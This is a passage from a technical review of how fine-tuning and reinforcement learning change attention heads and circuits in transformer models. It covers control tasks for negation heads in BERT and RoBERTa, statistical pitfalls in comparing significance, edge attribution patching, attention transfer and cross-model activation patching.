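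*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined three families of models that answer questions about images. Each family had a version with only supervised tuning and a version with reinforcement learning added, which isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than a comparison with the original pretrained model would. In all three families, the tokens of the written reasoning attended more to the image after reinforcement learning. The increase was mostly in the middle and late layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

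Attention to the image increased more consistently than the models' skills did. The models' average benchmark scores rose at each stage of training, but their scores on separate tests of vision and of text-only reasoning sometimes fell, so more attention to the image is not evidence of better vision.

Li and colleagues appear to have measured attention while each model wrote its own reasoning, so some of the difference could come from the length or content of what the two versions wrote.

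Their weight measurements provide some evidence that fine-tuning can change attention maps and weights in different layers. Both stages of training changed the weights most in the middle third of the layers, but the extra attention to the image extended into the late layers. This would be expected if changes in earlier layers alter the attention of later heads. The evidence is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning also changed the late layers' weights, and freezing those layers during training removed most of its benefit.

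### What the studies have in common

The lowest layers usually change least. GPT-2 tuned to summarise is the clearest exception, but Granite's leakage and REVE's response to visual targets also changed in fairly low layers. The usual pattern arises partly because differences build up from one layer to the next, so it is weaker evidence of where a model stores a new skill than it seems.

Several studies also found that attention moved towards the parts of the input that are useful for the new task, such as the search query, the stated preference or the image. But the researchers chose these categories in advance, so they would have missed a shift towards tokens outside them. Finding unexpected changes requires comparing whole maps, and those comparisons have the problems with sinks and averaging described earlier.

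In the available evidence, the task matters most, because BERT and REVE each changed at very different depths on different tasks. The choice of measure can matter as much, as it did in Granite. The tuning method may matter too, but full tuning and adapters differed little in GPT-2. The effect of modality is unclear, because the EEG models also differ from the language models in size, training and depth, and results vary as much between tasks within REVE as they do between the language models.

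The layers that change most when a model is tuned on one task are therefore a poor guide to which findings will survive tuning on another. BERT's direct-object head, 8-10, is below the two layers that changed most on the GLUE tasks, so it might change little when BERT is tuned on them. But tuning on parsing changed BERT's vectors from layer 5 up, so it might also change this head, and parsing is the task for which a head that tracks grammar should matter most.

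## How can one tell a task-related change from a side effect of training?

Fine-tuning can change an attention head for reasons that have little to do with the task. The model is trained on a new kind of text, gradients from a new output layer pass back through all the layers, and many small updates change weights that the task doesn't need. To separate these side effects from task-related changes, researchers can fine-tune a second copy of the model on a control task that doesn't require the knowledge under study, then compare the two copies. Zhao and Bethard did this for negation in 2020, with two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa.

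### Grammar heads without a control

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) checked whether heads that track grammar still do so after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT-large to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and another to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). For each grammatical relation, they reported the accuracy of the best of the model's 384 heads. For direct objects, it was 86.4% before fine-tuning, 84.2% after CoLA and 83.0% after MNLI. So some head still tracked direct objects after either task, but it may not have been the same head each time.

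The largest gains came from fine-tuning on MNLI. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 34.5% on adverbial clauses, and from 48.1% to 63.0% on clausal subjects, such as "what she said" in "What she said surprised him". Htut and colleagues suggest that a task about meaning encourages attention over longer distances. But clausal subjects are rare, and all the published percentages for them fit a sample of 27. If that was the sample size, the number correct rose from 13 to 17. The "cased" BERT-large, which distinguishes capital letters and had no such fine-tuning, would have got 15 right.

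Zhao and Bethard raised two objections. Without a control task, nobody can tell whether the gain is larger than any further training would have produced. The study also reported only the best head for each relation, so other heads could have improved a great deal without changing the result, as long as none overtook the best one.

### Heads as detectors of negation

A word such as "not" or "no" negates only some of the words in a sentence. Linguists call the negating word the cue and the words it affects its scope. Zhao and Bethard hypothesised that in some heads, words in the scope give their largest attention weight to the cue, while words outside it attend mainly to something else. Every head can then be used as a classifier without any training, by marking a word as in scope if its largest weight falls on the cue.

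One of their examples, from a Sherlock Holmes story, contains the words "and you know not whether for good or ill". Everything except "and" is in the scope of "not". Suppose that in some head, "and", "you", "know" and "whether" each have their largest attention weight on "not", and the other words don't. Three of those four words are in scope, so the head's precision is 75%. Seven words are in scope, not counting "not" itself, so its recall is three out of seven, or 43%. The F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either figure is low, is 55.

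Zhao and Bethard compared the heads with two simple rules. Marking every word as in scope gives an F1 of 50.7, with 34.0% precision and 100% recall. The best fixed-distance rule, in which each word attends to the one before it, gives 20.4. The average head in pretrained BERT-base scored 9.0, but head 8-4 scored 53.8. Head 8-4's attention to the cue depended much more on whether a word was in scope than on the word's distance from the cue.

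The best head scored 41.0 in BERT-large, 31.1 in RoBERTa-base and 32.3 in RoBERTa-large. All three beat the fixed-distance rule but not the rule that marks everything. Only BERT-base had a head that beat both. The rule that marks everything has an unfair advantage, though, because it is given the cue's position and a head has to find it.

### Tuning on arbitrary labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea of a control task for probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's vectors. A probe can score well by memorising which word has which label, so Hewitt and Liang also trained each probe on labels assigned to words at random. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and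 92.8%. The second probe was better at memorising, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence that the vectors contain information about part of speech.

Zhao and Bethard used the same kind of labels to measure how training changes attention. Hewitt and Liang had left the language model unchanged and trained only the probe, so their control measured what the probe could memorise. Zhao and Bethard tuned the whole model on the control task and then looked at its attention maps directly, without a probe.

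In the real task, the model labels each token as inside or outside the scope, with the cue marked by curly brackets. In the control task, Zhao and Bethard arbitrarily assigned each distinct token a fixed label, in about the same proportions as the real labels. If "good" is labelled in scope, it has that label in every sentence. The model can only memorise these labels, so the researchers tested it on tokens that had occurred in training.

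Zhao and Bethard tuned each model ten times on each task, using 662 training examples. All the models learned both tasks. BERT-base reached an F1 of 92.8 on negation and 95.9% accuracy on the arbitrary labels. On real negation, the BERT-base tuned on arbitrary labels had a precision of 34.8%, about the same as marking words at random.

### What the control changed in the results

The table gives the F1 of the average head, with the standard deviation over the ten runs:

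| Model | Before tuning | After the control task | After the negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 1.2 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 ± 0.2 | 8.0 ± 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 13.4 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 ± 1.3 | 13.2 ± 2.7 |

Tuning on negation raised the score by 2.1 points in both BERT-base and BERT-large. Tuning on the control task did not change BERT-base's score but raised BERT-large's by 2.4 points, so BERT-large's improvement after negation tuning is not evidence that it learned to attend to negation cues. A later survey, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes the improvement in all four models as evidence that BERT encodes negation scope, but does not mention the control task when it discusses the study.

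The F1 score itself may be one reason that training on arbitrary labels makes heads look better at negation. The average head has very low recall, so it can raise its F1 by attending to the negation cue more often, even if it doesn't distinguish words inside the scope from words outside it. In BERT-large, the control task raised average recall from 3.3% to 4.6%, while precision fell from 45.4% to 44.8%.

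The F1 of head 8-4 in BERT-base rose from 53.8 to 67.7 after negation tuning and was 53.1 after the control task. The control task did alter what this head attends to, but the F1 barely changed because precision fell from 76.2% to 65.0% while recall rose from 41.5% to 47.5%.

Heads that already detected negation well didn't generally improve more than the others. In BERT-base, a head's initial score hardly predicted its gain, and in the other three models the better heads tended to gain slightly less. Part of this may be a floor effect, since a head that starts near zero has little room to get worse. Even so, the best negation heads in the pretrained model are a poor guide to which heads fine-tuning will strengthen.

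### Do the smaller models really differ from the larger ones?

Zhao and Bethard tested the difference between negation tuning and control tuning in each model. The difference was statistically significant in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base but not in the two large models. They conclude that only the base models improved more than their controls, and that the large models may represent negation in some other way.

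A significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the models differ. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) is the classic statement of this point. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would read as strong evidence and no evidence. These correspond to effects of 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors. If they came from two identical experiments, the gap would be only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which could easily arise by chance.

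The mistake is common in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found that 111 of 200 articles tested females and males separately and treated the different p-values as a sex difference. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the case where an intervention has a significant effect, the control condition doesn't, and the researchers conclude that the intervention worked better. Zhao and Bethard avoided this by comparing the two tuning tasks directly, but their conclusion about model size has the same problem because they did not directly compare the gain in a base model with the gain in the corresponding large one.

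The published figures are enough to make that comparison approximately. For each model, the gain over control is the mean after negation tuning minus the mean after control tuning. With standard deviations $s_N$ and $s_C$ over ten runs each, its standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_N^2+s_C^2}{10}}$$

For BERT-base this is the square root of (1.44 + 0.16)/10, or 0.40. The following values are calculated from Zhao and Bethard's figures and do not appear in their paper:

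| Model | Gain over control | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.1 | 0.40 | 5.3 |
| BERT-large | −0.3 | 0.73 | −0.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.4 | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.7 | 0.95 | 1.8 |

BERT-base gained 2.4 points more than BERT-large, a difference of almost three standard errors (SE 0.83). RoBERTa-large gained 0.3 points more than RoBERTa-base (SE 1.06), but its gain missed significance because its runs varied more. If Zhao and Bethard had tuned RoBERTa-large 20 times per task and found the same means and spread, its gain would have been 2.5 standard errors.

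RoBERTa-large looks even better on precision alone. Its heads averaged 54.2% precision after negation tuning and 48.2% after the control task, a gain of 6.0 points (standard error 1.3). RoBERTa-base gained only 1.8 points (standard error 0.8). A word that attended most to the cue was therefore clearly more likely to be in scope in the negation-tuned RoBERTa-large than in the control version. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the larger model stopped using this encoding.

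Averaging over heads also makes the same change look smaller in a model with more heads. Suppose negation tuning improves ten heads by 20 points each and leaves the rest unchanged, both in a model with 144 heads and in one with 384. The average rises by 1.4 points in the smaller model and by 0.5 in the larger one.

The two model sizes differ more clearly in the control condition. Training on arbitrary labels changed the average score by 0.0 and −0.1 points in the two base models, but raised it by 2.4 and 2.1 points in the large ones. Zhao and Bethard's data therefore suggest that irrelevant training changes attention more in large models. They provide weaker evidence that large models encode negation differently. However, all the runs of each model started from the same pretrained weights, so their spread reflects only the randomness of fine-tuning, and another pretrained BERT-large might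 respond differently.

### Agreement between two datasets

A head's score on the Sherlock Holmes stories could improve because the head adapted to that text and its annotation rules. Zhao and Bethard therefore also tested the tuned models on SFU Review, a collection of film, book and product reviews with different annotation rules. They ranked the heads by F1 on each dataset and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of heads, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

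| Model | Before tuning | After the control task | After the negation task | Gain over control (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.415 | 0.409 | 0.516 | 0.107 (0.010) |
| BERT-large | 0.482 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.524 (0.024) |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.531 | 0.044 (0.012) |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.493 | 0.561 | 0.584 | 0.023 (0.019) |

In BERT-base, the share of pairs in the same order rose from 71% to 76% after negation tuning. The reported p-value for the comparison with the control is 0.00001083, the smallest a two-sided rank test can give for two groups of ten, so all ten negation-tuned models had more consistent heads than any control-tuned model. This is the strongest evidence in the study that tuning strengthened something general about negation.

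The cross-dataset test doesn't show that RoBERTa-large gained less than RoBERTa-base, although Zhao and Bethard treat RoBERTa-large as the exception because it is the only model without a significant gain over its control. The two models' gains differ by only 0.021, with a standard error of about 0.023. If the heads are ranked by precision instead of F1, RoBERTa-large gains more than RoBERTa-base (0.127 compared with 0.065). RoBERTa-large also had the highest agreement of any model after negation tuning, and it stands out mainly because its control was nearly as consistent.

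BERT-large poses the opposite problem. Its gain over the control is very large, but almost all of it arises because agreement between the two rankings almost disappeared in the control models. Compared with the pretrained model, negation tuning raised τ by only 0.048. Researchers should report results for the pretrained, control and task-tuned models, because a gain over the control alone can mean either that the real task strengthened a pattern or that the control task destroyed it.

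### What arbitrary labels leave out

Training on random labels can damage what a model learned earlier. In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) fine-tuned a small pretrained image network and found that its internal representations changed more when the labels were more random. With completely random labels, the representations became closer to those of the untrained network than to those of the pretrained one. Zhao and Bethard's labels were less disruptive, since each word kept the same label, and agreement collapsed only in BERT-large. That model was also the only one that memorised the labels perfectly, with 100% accuracy in all ten runs. Zhao and Bethard suggest this might explain its unusual pattern, although RoBERTa-base reached 98.3% without a similar collapse.

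A bigger weakness is that the control task doesn't require context. The model can label "good" correctly just by recognising the word, whereas the negation task requires it to relate each word to a marked word elsewhere in the sentence. Fine-tuning on any task of that kind might make heads attend more to the marked word, even if the task has nothing to do with negation. A stricter control could put the brackets around an arbitrary word and ask the model to label the five words after it. If attention to the marked word rose just as much, the result could be explained without knowledge of negation. Zhao and Bethard recommend trying a range of tasks that are more or less relevant to negation.

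Newer control tasks preserve more of the real task's structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on vectors from different positions in a model's written reasoning, where some positions succeed more often than others. One of its controls shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position, so the probe can't beat the control by recognising the position alone. The equivalent control for negation would shuffle scope labels among words at the same distance from the cue. A model could then learn that words close to a cue are usually in scope, but not which of them are.

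Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, applied similar controls to fine-tuning. They trained a small language model on single-word answers that a copy tuned to write code had given to prompts unrelated to code. The model then solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems. When the same answers were paired with the wrong prompts during training, it solved 45.9%. Three other controls, including one with randomly drawn answers, gave 45.1% to 46.7%. Because the controls agree so closely, the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

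The two tasks should also involve the same amount of training. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores of 0.8397 after tuning with correct labels and 0.8392 after tuning with scrambled ones. The paper does not conclude that the labels made no difference, partly because tuning with correct labels could run for up to 20 passes through the data and tuning with scrambled labels for only 10. Zhao and Bethard allowed 50 passes for both tasks, but kept the model from the pass that scored best on that task's test data. The negation and control models may therefore have had different amounts of training.

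Another kind of control uses the real task without pretraining. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) compares a fine-tuned network with one trained on the same task from random weights. In the fine-tuned network, the most important heads were in later layers and had generic-looking attention patterns. The network trained from scratch relied on first-layer heads with more task-specific patterns. Unlike an arbitrary-label control, which shows the changes any further training would cause, this comparison helps show which patterns a model inherits from pretraining.

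### Other ways to encode negation

Zhao and Bethard studied one linguistic phenomenon and one way of encoding it, so a negative result doesn't mean that attention plays no part in how a large model handles negation. They point out that words in the scope might reach the cue through a chain of other words. They did not examine the value vectors, which determine what a head passes on.

Their scoring rule can miss direct attention too. It takes the largest weight over all input tokens, whereas Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's separators. If a head gives 0.50 of its attention to a separator and its attention to the cue triples from 0.10 to 0.30, the cue still doesn't have the largest weight, and the score stays the same. Leaving out the separators would create another problem, because words outside the scope need somewhere other than the cue to attend.

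Newer models have strong sinks, which makes this problem more serious. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured where the last token of a prompt attends in six model families. On average, 64% to 80% of its attention went to the first token and itself. If words in the scope of "not" behave similarly, they will rarely give "not" their largest weight.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that information about the cue reaches the negated words. They compared prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". By layer 4, a simple classifier given the vector at a phrase's last token could determine almost perfectly whether the phrase was negated. Since only attention moves information between tokens, early heads must have carried it there. This route is close to the one Zhao and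 Bethard proposed, though Zhou and colleagues studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far larger than BERT-large. But they didn't tune the models on negation or on a control task, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would strengthen that route.

Comparisons between model sizes benefit from controls even without fine-tuning. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) selected five heads in each of two Gemma 3 models and reset their outputs to what they would have been without the negation. This shifted the model's preference between the original answer and the alternative by 29.5% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 21.4% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Resetting five random heads shifted the preference by 12.0% in the smaller model and 2.1% in the larger. After subtracting those effects, the selected heads contributed slightly more in the larger model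 (19.3 points, versus 17.5 in the smaller), even though their raw effect was greater in the smaller one.

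## Does a model whose attention maps changed work differently?

A model may reach its answers much as it did before, even when a control task shows that a change in its attention is specific to the task. A head can also keep the same attention map but pass on different information. To find out whether a model works differently, researchers have to study its mechanism, meaning the components its output depends on and the information those components pass to each other.

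### Four possible cases

| | Same mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Same map** | Fine-tuning left this part of the model alone | The head reads the same tokens but passes on different information, or later layers use it differently |
| **Different map** | Attention moved between tokens that contribute the same, or no later layer uses the head's output | The head reads different tokens, and the answer depends on them |

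A model's attention map can change without the model working differently, and the reverse can also happen, because the map shows only how much weight each token gets. In the invented example from the first section, the row for "books" was (0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03) and the tokens' values were 0.1, 2, 1 and 1, which gave an output of 0.66. If fine-tuning swaps the last two weights, the map changes but the output stays at 0.66, because both tokens have a value of 1. If fine-tuning changes the value of "reads" from 2 to −2 but keeps the map the same, the output falls to −0.30. A change in this output affects the model's answer only if a later layer uses it.

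Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation and that tests must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a measure of how much the weights vary between random seeds. Even when they found very different weights that gave reliable predictions, those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic, so they concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the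 dispute rested on the assumption that an explanation should identify the input words that matter most for a prediction, which other methods are already designed to do. Whether a head keeps its role after fine-tuning is a different question, but Jain and Wallace's second finding is relevant to it because it means that a changed map need not change the output.

### How edge attribution patching works

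*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares how much each layer's attention changed during fine-tuning with how much that layer matters for the task. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for classifying reviews as positive or negative (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English sentences into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba). They measured the change in each layer as the average KL divergence between its pretrained and fine-tuned attention maps.

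They measured importance with edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. An edge is a connection from the output of one component, such as a head, to the input of a later one. Ordinary activation patching tests an edge by replacing what it carries and running the model again, so it needs a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

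1. Make a corrupted copy of each input without the decisive information. In this study, the researchers masked the words that expressed the sentiment, the answer within the passage, or the whole English sentence.
2. Choose a number that measures success. They used the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong answer.
3. Run the model on both versions and record how much the corruption changes what each edge carries.
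4. Run one backward pass on the clean input to obtain the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change at the receiving component on the number from step 2.
5. Multiply the change by the gradient, average over the inputs and take the absolute value.
6. Rank the edges and keep the highest. The study kept 400 and added up their scores within each layer.

For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

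$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathrm{mean}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}L(x)\cdot\Delta a_v(x)\big]\Big|$$

where $L$ is the measure of success, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $\Delta a_v$ is the change that reaches $v$ when $u$ receives the corrupted input. Suppose an edge carries a single number, the corruption changes it by 0.4, and $L$ changes by 3 for each unit. The estimated effect is then 1.2.

The estimate assumes that $L$ keeps changing at the same rate, so it can be wrong where the response levels off. Syed and colleagues also warn that the method fails when the gradient is zero. This happens if $L$ is the KL divergence from the model's own undisturbed output, because that divergence starts at its minimum.

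### Do the layers that change most matter most?

In all four models, importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention were. The layers whose attention changed most were not reliably the most important. The paper calls the relationship weak but gives no correlation coefficient, so readers have to judge its strength from charts.

Because the scores are estimates, the researchers also patched the top 400 edges directly, replacing their values with those from corrupted inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The selected edges therefore matter more than others, but patching any 400 edges would have caused much of the drop.

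The comparison of layers has two weaknesses. A layer's importance score includes its feed-forward network, while the KL divergence covers only its heads, so a layer could score high on importance even if its heads contributed nothing. The researchers also calculated importance only in the fine-tuned models. Their results are evidence that a changed map is a poor guide to importance, but they can't show whether fine-tuning changed which components were important.

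The study also checked whether induction heads, which it identified by their attention, were among the important heads, meaning those connected by the top 400 edges. It measured overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The highest overlap was 16.7%, in GPT-2 tuned to answer questions on CoQA, which means that 19 of the 24 induction heads were among the 109 important heads. Since GPT-2 has only 144 heads, a random 24 would include about 18 important ones. After tuning on SST-2, a sentiment task, only 2 of the 24 induction heads were among the 80 important heads, although chance would give about 13.

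A component can also stay important while its function changes. Tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and tended to harm it more when the two tasks shared more of their top edges. When the researchers froze the shared components during tuning, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than with ordinary tuning in all nine combinations they tried. They report no comparison with freezing equally many random components, which might also have limited the harm.

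### Do smaller models change more?

The same study concludes from the KL averages given earlier (7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B) that smaller models change more. But the two models also belong to different generations and were trained differently. Llama-2-7B went through the SST-2 examples twice in batches of 16, and Llama-3.2-1B went through them three times in batches of 32. The larger model therefore saw each example less often but received more updates, about 1,900 compared with 1,400. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result.

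The high values are also suspicious in themselves. The KL divergence from any row of attention weights to a uniform row over $n$ tokens is at most $\ln n$, which is 6.9 nats for the longest training texts (1,024 tokens) and 5.5 for the 256-token limit in translation. If the test texts were no longer than these limits, an average of 7 to 10 is higher than it would be if fine-tuning had made every map uniform. Near-zero weights in the fine-tuned maps probably cause much of the divergence.

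Two earlier results suggest the opposite. Among the instruction-tuned models that Gao and colleagues examined, only the larger Vicuna changed more than the reference they used. Zhao and Bethard's arbitrary labels also affected the large models more than the base ones. A fairer test would fine-tune several model sizes from one generation in the same way and compare their attention maps by JS divergence.

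### Keeping the maps and replacing everything else

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) separated attention maps from the rest of a model in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. They started with a large image transformer pretrained to fill in missing patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They then trained a new model, with random initial weights, to classify the photographs with the help of the pretrained model's maps.

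Two methods transfer attention maps from a pretrained model to a new one. In Attention Copy, both models process each image, and the new model uses the pretrained model's maps instead of computing any of its own. In Attention Distillation, the new model computes its own maps, and training penalises differences between these and the pretrained model's maps. Only Attention Copy guarantees that the two models' maps are identical.

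| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Maps copied from the pretrained model | 85.1% |
| Maps copied from the fine-tuned model | 85.6% |
| Maps distilled from the pretrained model | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the pretrained weights | 85.7% |

Copying the pretrained maps gave 78% of the benefit of fine-tuning, and distilling them gave all of it. Copying maps from an untrained model reduced accuracy to 72.7%. Using maps from the fine-tuned model instead of the pretrained one added only 0.5 points, so fine-tuning's changes to the maps seem to have mattered little for this task.

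The new models had nevertheless learned different internal features. Their token vectors differed from the fine-tuned model's about as much as those of a model trained from scratch did. Averaging the predictions of the distilled and fine-tuned models raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that the two made partly different errors. With Attention Copy, then, a whole model can have the same attention maps as another but a different mechanism.

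Attention transfer worked less well when the pretraining images differed from those in the task. On the 2017 version of iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, fine-tuning reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for distilled maps and 69.1% for copied ones. Training from scratch reached only 49.7%, so the maps still helped a lot. When the pretraining images came from COCO, another photograph collection, copying gave 83.1% on ImageNet and fine-tuning gave 85.2%. In locating objects in COCO photographs, distillation gained 4.5 points over training from scratch, while fine-tuning gained 7.2. In a smaller model, copying gave 82.0% on ImageNet, slightly less than the 82.5% from scratch.

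The distilled and fine-tuned models were equally accurate on ordinary images, but they also differed on harder ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the distilled model scored 54.3% and the fine-tuned model 56.5%. Equal scores on a single test set are therefore weak evidence that two models work the same way.

### A mechanism that fine-tuning strengthened

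Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether the same heads still did a task after fine-tuning. The model reads sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", which describe the object in each of seven boxes, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". The researchers used path patching, which changes what passes along one path through the model and leaves the rest untouched (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). They found a circuit of 72 heads among the 1,024 in Llama-7B, a first-generation LLaMA model.

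They then replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured how well the model still did. They repeated this with the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
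| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with adapters | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. In both models tuned on arithmetic, the original 72 heads were more accurate than the full pretrained model. A new search in these models found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened the old circuit and added to it.

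The heads also kept their roles. Some transmit the position of the correct object, and others, called Value Fetchers, attend to the object and retrieve it. Prakash and colleagues established this by taking pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the position of the object, transferring the heads' outputs from one prompt to the other, and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. The same groups of heads responded to the same kinds of information in all four models.

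To find out where the improvement came from, they introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same prompt and replaces a head's output in one with the same head's output from the other. When they transferred the Value Fetchers' outputs from the models tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, it performed as well as those models. But the Value Fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs already include any improvements from earlier heads. The improvement therefore passes through the Value Fetchers but may have started elsewhere. Transferring the outputs of the heads that transmit position also helped substantially, which suggests that part of the improvement did start elsewhere.

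### A mechanism that fine-tuning rewired

The pretrained Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose arithmetic tasks that pretrained models did badly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, from 18% to about 80%. They used a variant of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over five points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which makes a zero gradient less of a problem. At each checkpoint during fine-tuning, they kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

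The circuit's components, called nodes, stayed largely the same. The connections between them, called edges, changed two to three times as fast as the nodes, relative to the initial number of each. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the lowest layers changed little. The changes became smaller from one checkpoint to the next. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganised the connections, in contrast to the earlier finding that it added components to an existing circuit.

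Part of this difference between nodes and edges comes from how they are counted. A node remains in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a head has 40 edges in the circuit and ten of them change, a quarter of its edges are new but the node count is the same. Edges close to the 5% cut-off can also enter or leave because of small fluctuations in their scores. Comparing two fine-tuning runs with different seeds would show how much of the change comes from these fluctuations.

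It is also unclear what the circuit did before fine-tuning, because it reproduced most of the performance of a pretrained model that usually gave the wrong answer. Most of the original components survived in both studies, so the studies disagree less than they seem to. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and their roles, but did not count how many individual edges changed.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the changed edges could show where to add training capacity. They fine-tuned the pretrained model again, with larger adapters in the five layers where the edges had changed most. Over five seeds, accuracy on addition and subtraction averaged 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. The advantage was 10.5 points for number sequences but only 0.5 for multiplication and division. Adding capacity to the layers with the most changed edges therefore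 worked better than adding it to random layers, although the benefit varied widely between tasks.

### Patching one head after reinforcement learning

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, applied cross-model patching to three sizes of Qwen3. These models can write out long reasoning before they answer or skip it. In the non-reasoning mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the models on mathematics in this non-reasoning mode. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its responses became longer and more like those in its reasoning mode.

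To measure this shift inside the model, they took the difference between the original model's average token vectors in the two modes as a direction. They then replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with the output of the same head in the trained model, and measured how much of the trained model's shift this produced. The table lists the strongest head in each model:

| Model | Head | Share of the shift | Share on 60 other texts | Original attention to the empty block |
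|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19-13 | 54% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18-19 | 37% | 37% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18-19 | 44% | 44% | 25.2% |

The shares of all the patched heads sum to about 250% in the 8B model and −40% in the 1.7B model, where some heads had large negative effects. Because the shares do not sum to 100%, the 44% means that this head alone can produce that much of the shift, and the other heads do not simply account for the remaining 56%.

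These heads already had a related function before the training. When Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attended to it most, the original models moved 66% to 88% of the way towards their reasoning mode. Blocking it in random heads moved them at most 4% of the way. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked through heads that were already keeping the model out of its reasoning mode.

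The figures for single heads measure a shift in token vectors, not a gain in accuracy. To test the effect on accuracy, the researchers swapped the token vectors' values along eight directions between the original and trained 8B models, in every layer except the last. Giving the trained model the original model's values lowered its accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%, removing 75% of its gain from training. Giving the original model the trained model's values raised its accuracy from 18.9% to 30.0%, or half the gain. Swapping eight random directions had little effect, while swapping the eight along which the vectors vary most removed 22% of the gain from the trained model and transferred 25% to the original. Each condition had only 180 responses, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

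Zhu and colleagues did not compare the heads' attention maps before and after the training. A head's output depends on both its attention and its value vectors, so replacing the output doesn't show which of them changed.

Head 18-19 is the strongest in both the 4B and 8B models, and head 20-5 is among the top three in both. This overlap would be very unlikely if head numbers in the two models were unrelated. The models may have inherited weights from a common source, though the paper doesn't discuss this. If so, the two models are not independent evidence that a finding carries over between sizes.

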